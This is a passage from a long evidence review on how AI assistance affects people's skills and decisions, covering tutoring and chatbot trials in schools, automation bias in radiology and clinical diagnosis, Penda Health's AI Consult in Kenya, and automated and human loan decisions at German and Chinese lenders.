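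The researchers point out a flaw in this comparison. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left more weak participants among the AI users. In the second experiment, with 667 people, Liu and colleagues screened everyone on three easy problems before the assistant appeared. The gap in unaided performance shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points (10% against 7%), which could be due to chance.

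The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. In all three experiments, the AI group performed worse when working unaided. The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker, because it comes only from the flawed first experiment and the smallest of the three.

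People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the AI group probably did worse for another reason. The control group may have benefited from more practice, or the AI group may have stopped making an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone then feels harder. That would be a change in motivation rather than skill, which is also one explanation for the fall in detection among the Polish colonoscopists. Since the researchers tested people immediately, it isn't known whether the effect would last overnight.

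The second experiment also suggests that hints are harmless, but the evidence is limited because participants chose how to use the assistant. Of the people with the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, compared with 77% in the control group. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it at all, which gave them much the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 89%. Differences between people must therefore explain at least part of the pattern, even though the three easy screening problems had not revealed any.

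Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) suggests what people miss when they get answers. Researchers randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task and may have learned debugging by fixing them. Engineers would need the same skill to check AI-written code.

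Engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts tended to score well, and those who had it do the coding scored below 40%, but only two to seven people followed each pattern of use. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the main result runs against its commercial interest.

### What students do when they can choose

Even if a school buys a carefully designed tutor, students who tire of its hints can open ChatGPT at home, which students in the Turkish classrooms couldn't do. The benefit of withholding answers may therefore depend on whether students are supervised.

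Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of AI use in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The records don't show whether a student used AI, so the researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a diagram on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders (about ten years old).

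On college placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when nobody was supervising them, which suggests that they had not simply become more efficient. Among questions that the placement software had chosen at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests.

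A 25% fall in odds means that a student who used to get 80% of word problems right would now get 75%. FutureEd described the result as a drop from about 80% to about 60%, which would mean the odds fell by more than 60%. The 25% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from about 2% to 44%, because only 6,698 supervised answers met the researchers' conditions.

The fall in results on supervised tests and the rise on unsupervised ones could have different causes, so Rismanchian and colleagues go too far in arguing that only AI explains both. Students consulting a chatbot during unsupervised tests would be enough to produce the rise, while the fall might come from something else that makes word problems harder, such as weaker reading. The researchers found no such trend before ChatGPT, which counts against a slow decline in reading, but their test records begin only in the second half of 2020.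 The study times and test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Even so, the study describes ordinary homework on a scale no experiment could match, and its findings are in the same direction as the Turkish result. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data cannot establish whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population, because records of AI use don't show what people can do alone. Fan proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to independent tests, while randomly varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

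### Trials in which unaided scores rose

Some AI programmes have improved what students can do alone. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria that used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4. On a pen-and-paper test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, students randomly assigned to the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those outside it. The gain in English alone, the programme's main aim, was 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. For comparison, the loss from the plain chatbot in Turkey was about 0.19 standard deviations.

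According to Vota (2025), 800 students attended the classes, and teachers guided their exchanges with Copilot, which left less room to use the chatbot just to get answers. But these students also got six weeks of extra English lessons that the comparison group didn't, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. The trial is evidence for the programme as a whole, so a school that bought only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

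In a November 2026 evidence review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial in Sierra Leone. Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI had teachers build a Gemini tutor into half of their ordinary mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Among 1,423 students, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with standard teaching. The tutor replaced some normal lessons instead of adding to them, so the gain did not come from extra lessons. However, the lessons with the tutor also included pair work, objectives set by the teacher and class discussion, any of which could have helped. Students who were already stronger at mathematics gained more.

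A plain chatbot can also help, at least with a different kind of task. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. The AI group knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. These students were using the chatbot to learn new material, whereas the Turkish students were practising what they had just been taught. The gains lasted better among students who had asked for explanations than among those who had it draft the essay, though again the students chose how to use it. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* cites a randomised trial in which undergraduate physics students, who were also learning new material, learned more in less time with an AI tutor than in an active-learning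 class.

### Hints do not always win

Withholding answers, which the Turkish experiment seems to support, can also reduce learning. Walker and colleagues report an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026) with 199 American college students. Those who received the correct answer with an explanation straight away scored higher on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints, even though the students given hints felt more independent and put in more mental effort.

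Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the hints may explain the difference, since teachers wrote the guidance in Turkey and an AI system generated it in the later experiment. Timing may also matter. Cao's students seem to have received the answer as feedback on work they had submitted, when it could correct a mistake they had just made, whereas a Turkish student with the plain chatbot could get the answer before thinking about the problem.

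Making students try a problem before they get AI help does not reliably improve learning. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), graduate students wrote hints about faulty code. Those who could see the AI's version only after submitting their own produced better hints, but later test scores did not differ significantly. Fischer and colleagues (2025) made some German university students wait ten minutes before using a chatbot to study economics, and these students learned less than those who had it from the start.

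*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut, Sungu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to make a hint-giving tutor more effective. Almost 7,000 students aged about 11 to 14 practised mathematics on a computer platform, with or without an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a delayed test. Some students, chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. For them, the tutor improved performance on one item they had practised, but not on the broader test.

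This trial was much larger than the Turkish one and had a similar result. Withholding answers seems a sensible precaution when people need to learn the task, but neither trial gives schools much reason to expect better unaided results than ordinary practice would produce. Chatting with a tutor also takes time that students could spend on more problems.

### The evidence available to schools in 2026

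Some school districts have acted without waiting for better evidence. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) that New York City had announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

The Stanford review's research repository held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, but only 52 could credibly test cause and effect. Of these, 42 cover tools for students and 12 cover tools for educators, including AI that assists human tutors; some cover both. The reviewers used a language model for part of the screening, so they may have missed some good studies, but probably too few to change the conclusion that causal evidence is scarce. Most of the newer research on students took place in universities, and only five of the new student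 papers came from American schools.

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, and that neither use helps consistently. They also found that tools built for education don't always work better than general-purpose chatbots, so a product's label is a poor guide to how well it supports learning. Students' preferences are also a poor guide. In one experiment that Walker and colleagues cite, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 English teenagers study texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. The students preferred the chatbot, but those who used it alone learned the least.

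The biggest gap in the evidence is about long-term effects. Some gains have lasted a week, but the review found no evidence on whether AI tools produce longer-term ones. In one of the longer follow-ups, Barcaui (2025) gave Brazilian undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had prepared a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT scored lower. They had also spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have learned less mainly because they had studied less. Saving time is what attracts students with deadlines to the tool, and a school that wants to know how much learning they lose will have to test them without it weeks later.

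## Choosing who judges first: doctors and diagnostic AI

A hospital that pays for a diagnostic tool usually wants its doctors to see the tool's output before they treat the patient, but it can choose when they see it. In an AI-first order, the doctor reads the output before forming a judgement. Many imaging tools display their output alongside the case, so the doctor considers both at once. In a human-first order, the doctor records a judgement before seeing the output, then uses the output to check it.

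Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer still get practice and feedback, so this order ought to be better for their skill. However, most experiments have measured how the order affects decisions, not skill.

### Wrong suggestions displayed with the case

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps to decide what happens to the patient next. The screen displayed a suggested category from a simulated system that was presented as a new AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which established the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

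| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that the people checking it corrected. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, missed over half of the errors. If these rates held across the second set of 40, inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and very experienced ones about 71%. Accepting every suggestion without looking at the mammograms would have got 70% right.

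Every reading in the experiment came with a suggestion, so part of the gap between the columns reflects help from correct suggestions. Sánchez also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the tool was simulated and wrong unusually often. A more accurate tool would expose radiologists to fewer errors, though they might trust it more.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a small study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had wrongly marked a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

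A missing AI mark may be more dangerous than a false one, because it gives the radiologist nothing to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed that they looked less often and more briefly in those cases, so the AI seems to have affected how they searched as well as what they concluded.

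Radiologists may be more willing to overrule an AI system than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had read first. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to spot. But the AI made more mistakes than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first.

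### What AI training did not prevent

In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested three safeguards: showing users the system's confidence, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. A later trial gives some idea of what teaching can achieve.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or conventional references. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unaltered.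 For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians given unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

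Physicians who had taken a course in critical evaluation still accepted bad advice that they were free to ignore. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Warnings about particular cases seem to help. In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer ChatGPT model, and the advice again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. However, other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has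 planted, and they could be less useful against a natural mistake they would also make.

### Comparing the orders directly

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of timing AI output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output with the image, while the others saw it only after entering provisional answers, which they could then change.

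Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They therefore avoided some of its errors but also rejected some correct advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists on these images, yet those who saw its output immediately made only slightly better diagnoses, because they also followed more of its errors.

The radiologists who answered first rarely revised their answers when the AI disagreed. This supports the main objection to having doctors judge first, that they may anchor on their own first judgement. Reopening a finished case takes effort, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversals improved results. The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the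 AI.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first with human-first order. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's and criticise both. The human-first group averaged 75% on their initial answers, made with ordinary references but no AI, and 82% after using the AI. The AI-first group averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group.

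The three-point difference between the orders could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher, with an interval from one to 16. But the advice contained no planted errors, and the AI alone scored well above the unaided physicians. An order that encourages people to follow the tool will tend to do well in any test where the tool is usually right.

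These physicians were more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists. In the human-first group, scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. The written comparison of the two opinions may have helped, because it gave physicians reasons to reconsider. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a flag for each finding.

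When doctors judge first, their initial answers also give auditors a running record of what they decide without the tool. The record is an imperfect measure of unaided performance, because doctors may take less care when they know a check will follow, but collecting it is much less disruptive than switching the tool off.

### What committing first costs

Having doctors judge first appears to add little time. Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable difference in time between their two groups, although doctors who judge first will naturally be quick if they rarely reconsider their answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, human-first cases took an average of 688 seconds and AI-first cases 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the human-first group hadn't followed the instructions, for example by never giving the AI their own answers. Without them, the human-first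 average was 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer per case than AI-first.

That is an extra 15%, which a busy clinic would notice. But hurrying is also risky. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure made people rely more on the AI's predictions.

Human-first order can also make a language model's second opinion less independent. Physicians in the human-first group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and these sometimes influenced the model despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of human-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence as both improving and worsening the AI's recommendations. Software could avoid the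 problem by sending the model only the case notes and withholding the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

Doctors who commit to an answer before consulting AI can still be misled by bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, but also abandoned their correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

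At these rates, a tool can raise average accuracy while regularly leading doctors to abandon correct judgements. Among cases where either the doctor or the model is right, but not both, let *p* be the share where the model is right. Consulting the model then corrects the doctor's answer in 0.64*p* of these cases and makes it wrong in 0.35(1 − *p*). Accuracy rises whenever *p* is above about 0.35, so the model can raise overall accuracy even if it is wrong in most of these cases.

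The physicians followed the model's advice more often when they judged that a citation supported it, whether or not the advice was right. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Some may have judged the citation generously because the answer had already persuaded them.

### A tool that checks the clinician's own entries

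In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officers train for three years, plus a supervised internship, and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Njeri thought the boy had a cold. Then a yellow box on the computer advised checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

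The box came from AI Consult, which Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics, has built into its patient records. When a clinician enters the complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no concerns, and a yellow signal offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. The clinician therefore makes each judgement first, and the AI checks it within seconds.

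*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and physicians who didn't know which visits had involved AI rated a sample of the records. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and about 57% without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

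These are gains in assisted performance, but the study also contains some evidence of learning. Korom and colleagues tracked how often the first check on any part of a visit came back red, which reflects what the clinician had entered before receiving a warning about it. Among clinicians with the tool, this share fell from 45% of visits at the start to 35% at the end. For the others, the software ran without showing them its warnings, and their share stayed between 45% and 50%.

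The silent checks make this a good comparison. Penda adjusted the alert thresholds during the first month, but that alone should have changed the figures for both groups. An early warning could also have improved later entries in the same visit, since a fuller history leads to better treatment, but the share of first checks that came back red fell even when counting only the history.

What the clinicians learned is less clear. Mistakes were defined by GPT-4o's output, which was based only on what clinicians had written down. For example, missing vital signs triggered a red alert, so a clinician who started recording measurements they already took would get fewer alerts without getting better at diagnosis. The physicians' ratings can't settle this, because they rated only the final records, after clinicians had responded to any warnings.

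The clinicians also knew a check was coming, so it is unknown whether they would have kept up the improvement without one. Penda could find out by switching some of them to shadow mode for a few weeks. Even so, the result is encouraging. Unlike the colonoscopy software, AI Consult lets clinicians finish their own attempt before it flags what they may have missed.

### What the rollout needed from managers

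The previous version of Penda's AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that its use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months in 2024, and warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for help. The new version checked every visit automatically, but at the start of the rollout, clinicians with the tool still ended 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

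Some of the causes were practical. Managers who sat in on visits found that the software was often too slow to be useful, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, and Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. An alert is also awkward to act on once the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

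Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group without alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Since Penda improved the software and the coaching at about the same time, the study can't show how much each contributed. It also can't distinguish what clinicians learned from the alerts from what their coaches taught them.

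Acting on the alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. This increase is much larger than in the experiments with written cases. Some of the extra minutes presumably went on examinations and questions that the patient needed.

A later trial tested the tool without additional incentives to use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed patient records and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

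After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

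The article on the trial gives no figures for first-pass alerts over time, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier signs of learning. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, and some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult before. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's benefit.

The trial also shows why managers should be careful about rewarding compliance. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought only 284 of these responses were justified, so clinicians who held back were wrong more often than right. But under the measure Penda used in the first rollout, a clinician who correctly rejected a bad alert would get the same mark as one who ignored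 a good one.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a team also led by Agweyu examined 1,469 records from the older, on-request version. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Penda's audit of 100 cases from that version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was close to the later review's 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. If a manager ranks staff by unresolved alerts, someone needs to review a sample of the rejected alerts and give credit to clinicians who were right to reject them.

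## Deciding whether staff may overrule the tool: bank lending

Penda's clinicians could always ignore an alert, but some lenders let an AI system approve or reject loans and have their staff only pass on the result. Australian aged care similarly took away assessors' power to overrule a tool. Other lenders treat the system's output as advice. Staff who can't overrule the system get little practice at judging borrowers, but letting them overrule it may cost the lender money.

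### One loan request before and after CleverLoan

In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Strich, Mayer and Fiedler studied a large German banking group they call Main Finance. Its loan consultants used to work with a decision aid whose recommendations they could change or ignore. In 2017 the supplier launched a version of its software, CleverLoan (also a pseudonym), that makes the decision itself. It handles private loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured, for things like cars and home improvements.

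The researchers illustrate the change with a customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and a consultant, Sarah, who has known him for years. Under the old process, Tim explains his plans and finances to Sarah, who decides to grant the loan and tells him which documents to bring. Two weeks later she checks them and notices that he is sometimes overdrawn and still owes money to another bank. She approves the loan anyway because of their relationship, and sets the terms. Another department verifies the paperwork, Tim signs the contract the following week, and the money arrives five days later.

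With CleverLoan, Sarah types in Tim's details and clicks a button. Within a few minutes, the screen shows a rejection and guidance for explaining to Tim that he has too much debt and should reapply once he has repaid it. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, but Sarah can't change the decision or the terms. If CleverLoan had approved the loan, he would have had the money the same day.

Sarah's original decision could have been good or bad. She may have known things about Tim's reliability that no database records, or she may have been doing a friend a favour. Main Finance blamed its high default rates on inconsistent and subjective decisions by consultants. It was also losing customers to online banks that took days instead of weeks, and had too few qualified consultants and too many front-desk staff. Strich and colleagues report that CleverLoan helped with all of these problems, reducing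 defaults and raising profits, but give no figures.

### Why the same job felt like a demotion and a promotion

The researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 managers and 11 people at the supplier during 2019. Consultants who had done the job before CleverLoan mostly felt the tool had reduced them to data entry. They had needed special training and long experience to qualify, and one compared the old role to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people went to for advice. Another said of the current work that "anyone can do that". Consultants also had to defend decisions they couldn't explain, because the supplier didn't share the lending criteria with the bank's staff.

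Newcomers to lending felt promoted. Many had come from the front desk, where they greeted customers and filled in transfer forms. After a short training course, they had the same job description as the experienced consultants. They had never had the authority to approve loans, so they didn't miss it. One liked that "you can't actually make mistakes" when the system decides. Another was glad that a rejection on the screen ended arguments with customers.

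CleverLoan also made it easy for newcomers to hide what they didn't know. It told them what to say to customers, and a live chat with the supplier let them ask questions without their colleagues finding out. The chat usefully encouraged people to ask more questions, but it also gave newcomers fewer chances to learn from colleagues who used to make lending decisions. This seems likely to lead to never-skilling, since newcomers can work as loan consultants for years without ever judging whether a borrower will repay.

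But nobody tested either group. One experienced consultant said the newcomers would be helpless if the system went offline, which is plausible, but experienced staff had an interest in stressing the difference. When Strich and colleagues write that such systems can deskill employees, they mean that the job requires less skill. They did not measure whether the people doing it had lost any. Sarah might still judge loans well two years after she stopped making loan decisions. The bank could find out by giving both groups applications from before CleverLoan, with the names removed, and asking them to predict which borrowers repaid.

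The experienced consultants may also have gained some skills. CleverLoan notified them when a customer applied for credit elsewhere, and they had more time to offer savings plans or combine a customer's debts into one loan. They presented this as broader advice, but it is also selling, and a consultant can get very good at selling without getting any better at spotting bad loans.

### Overruling the system by changing the data

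Some experienced consultants found an unofficial way to overrule CleverLoan. They had worked out that it rejected people who had only recently moved to Germany and that it didn't verify how long an applicant had lived there. One consultant described changing an applicant's stay from one year to two, which could turn a red decision green.

The supplier introduced software to detect this kind of manipulation. It can identify when a consultant changes an entry after a rejection and tries again, although some of these changes correct honest typing errors. The supplier's former chief executive said the company usually took no action over a single consultant but responded when it found a cluster of cases in one branch.

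If a bank removes the official override, staff might therefore still overrule the system by making false entries, which are harder for the bank to learn from. An official override leaves a record of who disagreed with the system and why, and the bank can later check whether the borrower repaid. A false entry hides the disagreement and corrupts the data that the supplier uses to revise the lending criteria, because a recent arrival who repays will be recorded as a long-term resident. We can't tell from the interviews whether the consultants who cheated for customers they liked were good judges of character.

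### A Chinese lender that brought judgement back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-business lender in Zhejiang province where loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI system could no longer compensate for risky borrowers by charging them more. Competition had also pushed the company to lend to a broader range of small businesses, whose prospects are harder to assess from data.

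The new officers were experienced hires from other financial institutions, not the people who had made the decisions before 2021. The company could restore human judgement after two and a half years without it because other lenders had kept training people. If most lenders had switched to systems like CleverLoan, the company would have had fewer experienced officers to hire.

Under the new arrangement, a customer officer helps the applicant apply, and the AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or rejection, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and records the reasons. Because loan officers see the recommendation before they decide, their decisions don't show what they would have done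 without it.

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers approved about 61% of these after an AI system had recommended rejecting the application. They also lent more than the system recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with 127,000), at lower interest rates and for longer.

To judge whether these changes helped, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have made by following the AI system. On average, officers' changes raised profit by 0.2% of the amount lent, or about 200 yuan per 100,000. The median was also about 0.2%, and they report that profit rose on 57% of the loans and fell on the rest. The standard deviation was much larger than the average, at about six percentage points.

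The average does not reliably show that officers beat the AI system, because it depends on the interest rate assumed for applications the system had rejected. The researchers assume that the company would have lent that money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. This seems more realistic than assuming it would have lent to the rejected applicants at the rates the AI system suggested for them. But those suggested rates were higher, and using them would raise the system's average rate from about 16.4% to 18.2%, which could easily cancel a gain of 0.2%.

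There are two other reasons for caution. The officers approved about 27% more credit than the AI system recommended but made only about 9% more profit, so profit per yuan of approved credit was roughly 15% lower. The calculation assumes the lender borrows at the rate Chinese banks charge each other, but a small lender probably pays more, which would make the extra lending less worthwhile. The researchers also assume that loans under the AI system's recommendations would have defaulted as often as the actual ones did, so the comparison ignores any defaults the system would have avoided. That may not matter much here, since the company almost always recovered the principal eventually.

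### What made officers' judgement useful or harmful

The study is more informative about when officers helped. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments to identify soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to put in a database. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayments. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. Officers' changes added about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points more profit on loans with comments like these than on other loans. The difference was about 0.2 points for loans with comments about business prospects, and about the same for loans referred by existing clients or acquaintances.

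By contrast, the officer's contribution was one point lower when the officer and the borrower came from the same hometown. Favouritism is the more likely explanation, because the contribution should have been higher if a shared hometown mainly gave officers better information. This makes Main Finance's distrust of decisions like Sarah's look more reasonable. But a referral from an acquaintance is also a personal connection, and referrals were associated with higher profit, so a lender can't simply tell officers to ignore everything they learn through other people.

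Officers also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The company encouraged this comparison with a large screen in the meeting room that showed everyone's progress in real time. Officers' contribution was about 0.7 points lower under this pressure. It was also slightly lower during the busiest hours of the day and around public holidays, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue.

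The largest effect was on loans to people who already owed money to other lenders, where the officers' contribution was about 1.5 points lower. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They argue that the AI system has an advantage in complicated cases and that officers should have deferred to it more. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But the data don't measure officers' attitudes to the AI system, and officers may instead have cut rates to win the business, since a borrower with several lenders has more bargaining power.

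None of these factors would let a manager predict which changes will pay off. Even with controls for the month, the industry and the officer, each one explains only 1 or 2% of the variation in profit. They are more useful for designing rules for the whole department, such as not assigning officers to applicants from their hometown.

### Changing how the company evaluated officers

On 1 July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers. Before then, it had no explicit measure of loan quality. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

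The table compares the officers' contribution to profit before and after the change. Each figure is the difference between loans with the stated feature and other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Feature of the loan | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Comment about family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment about business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower from the same hometown | −1.57 | −0.31 |
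| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Approved during the busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

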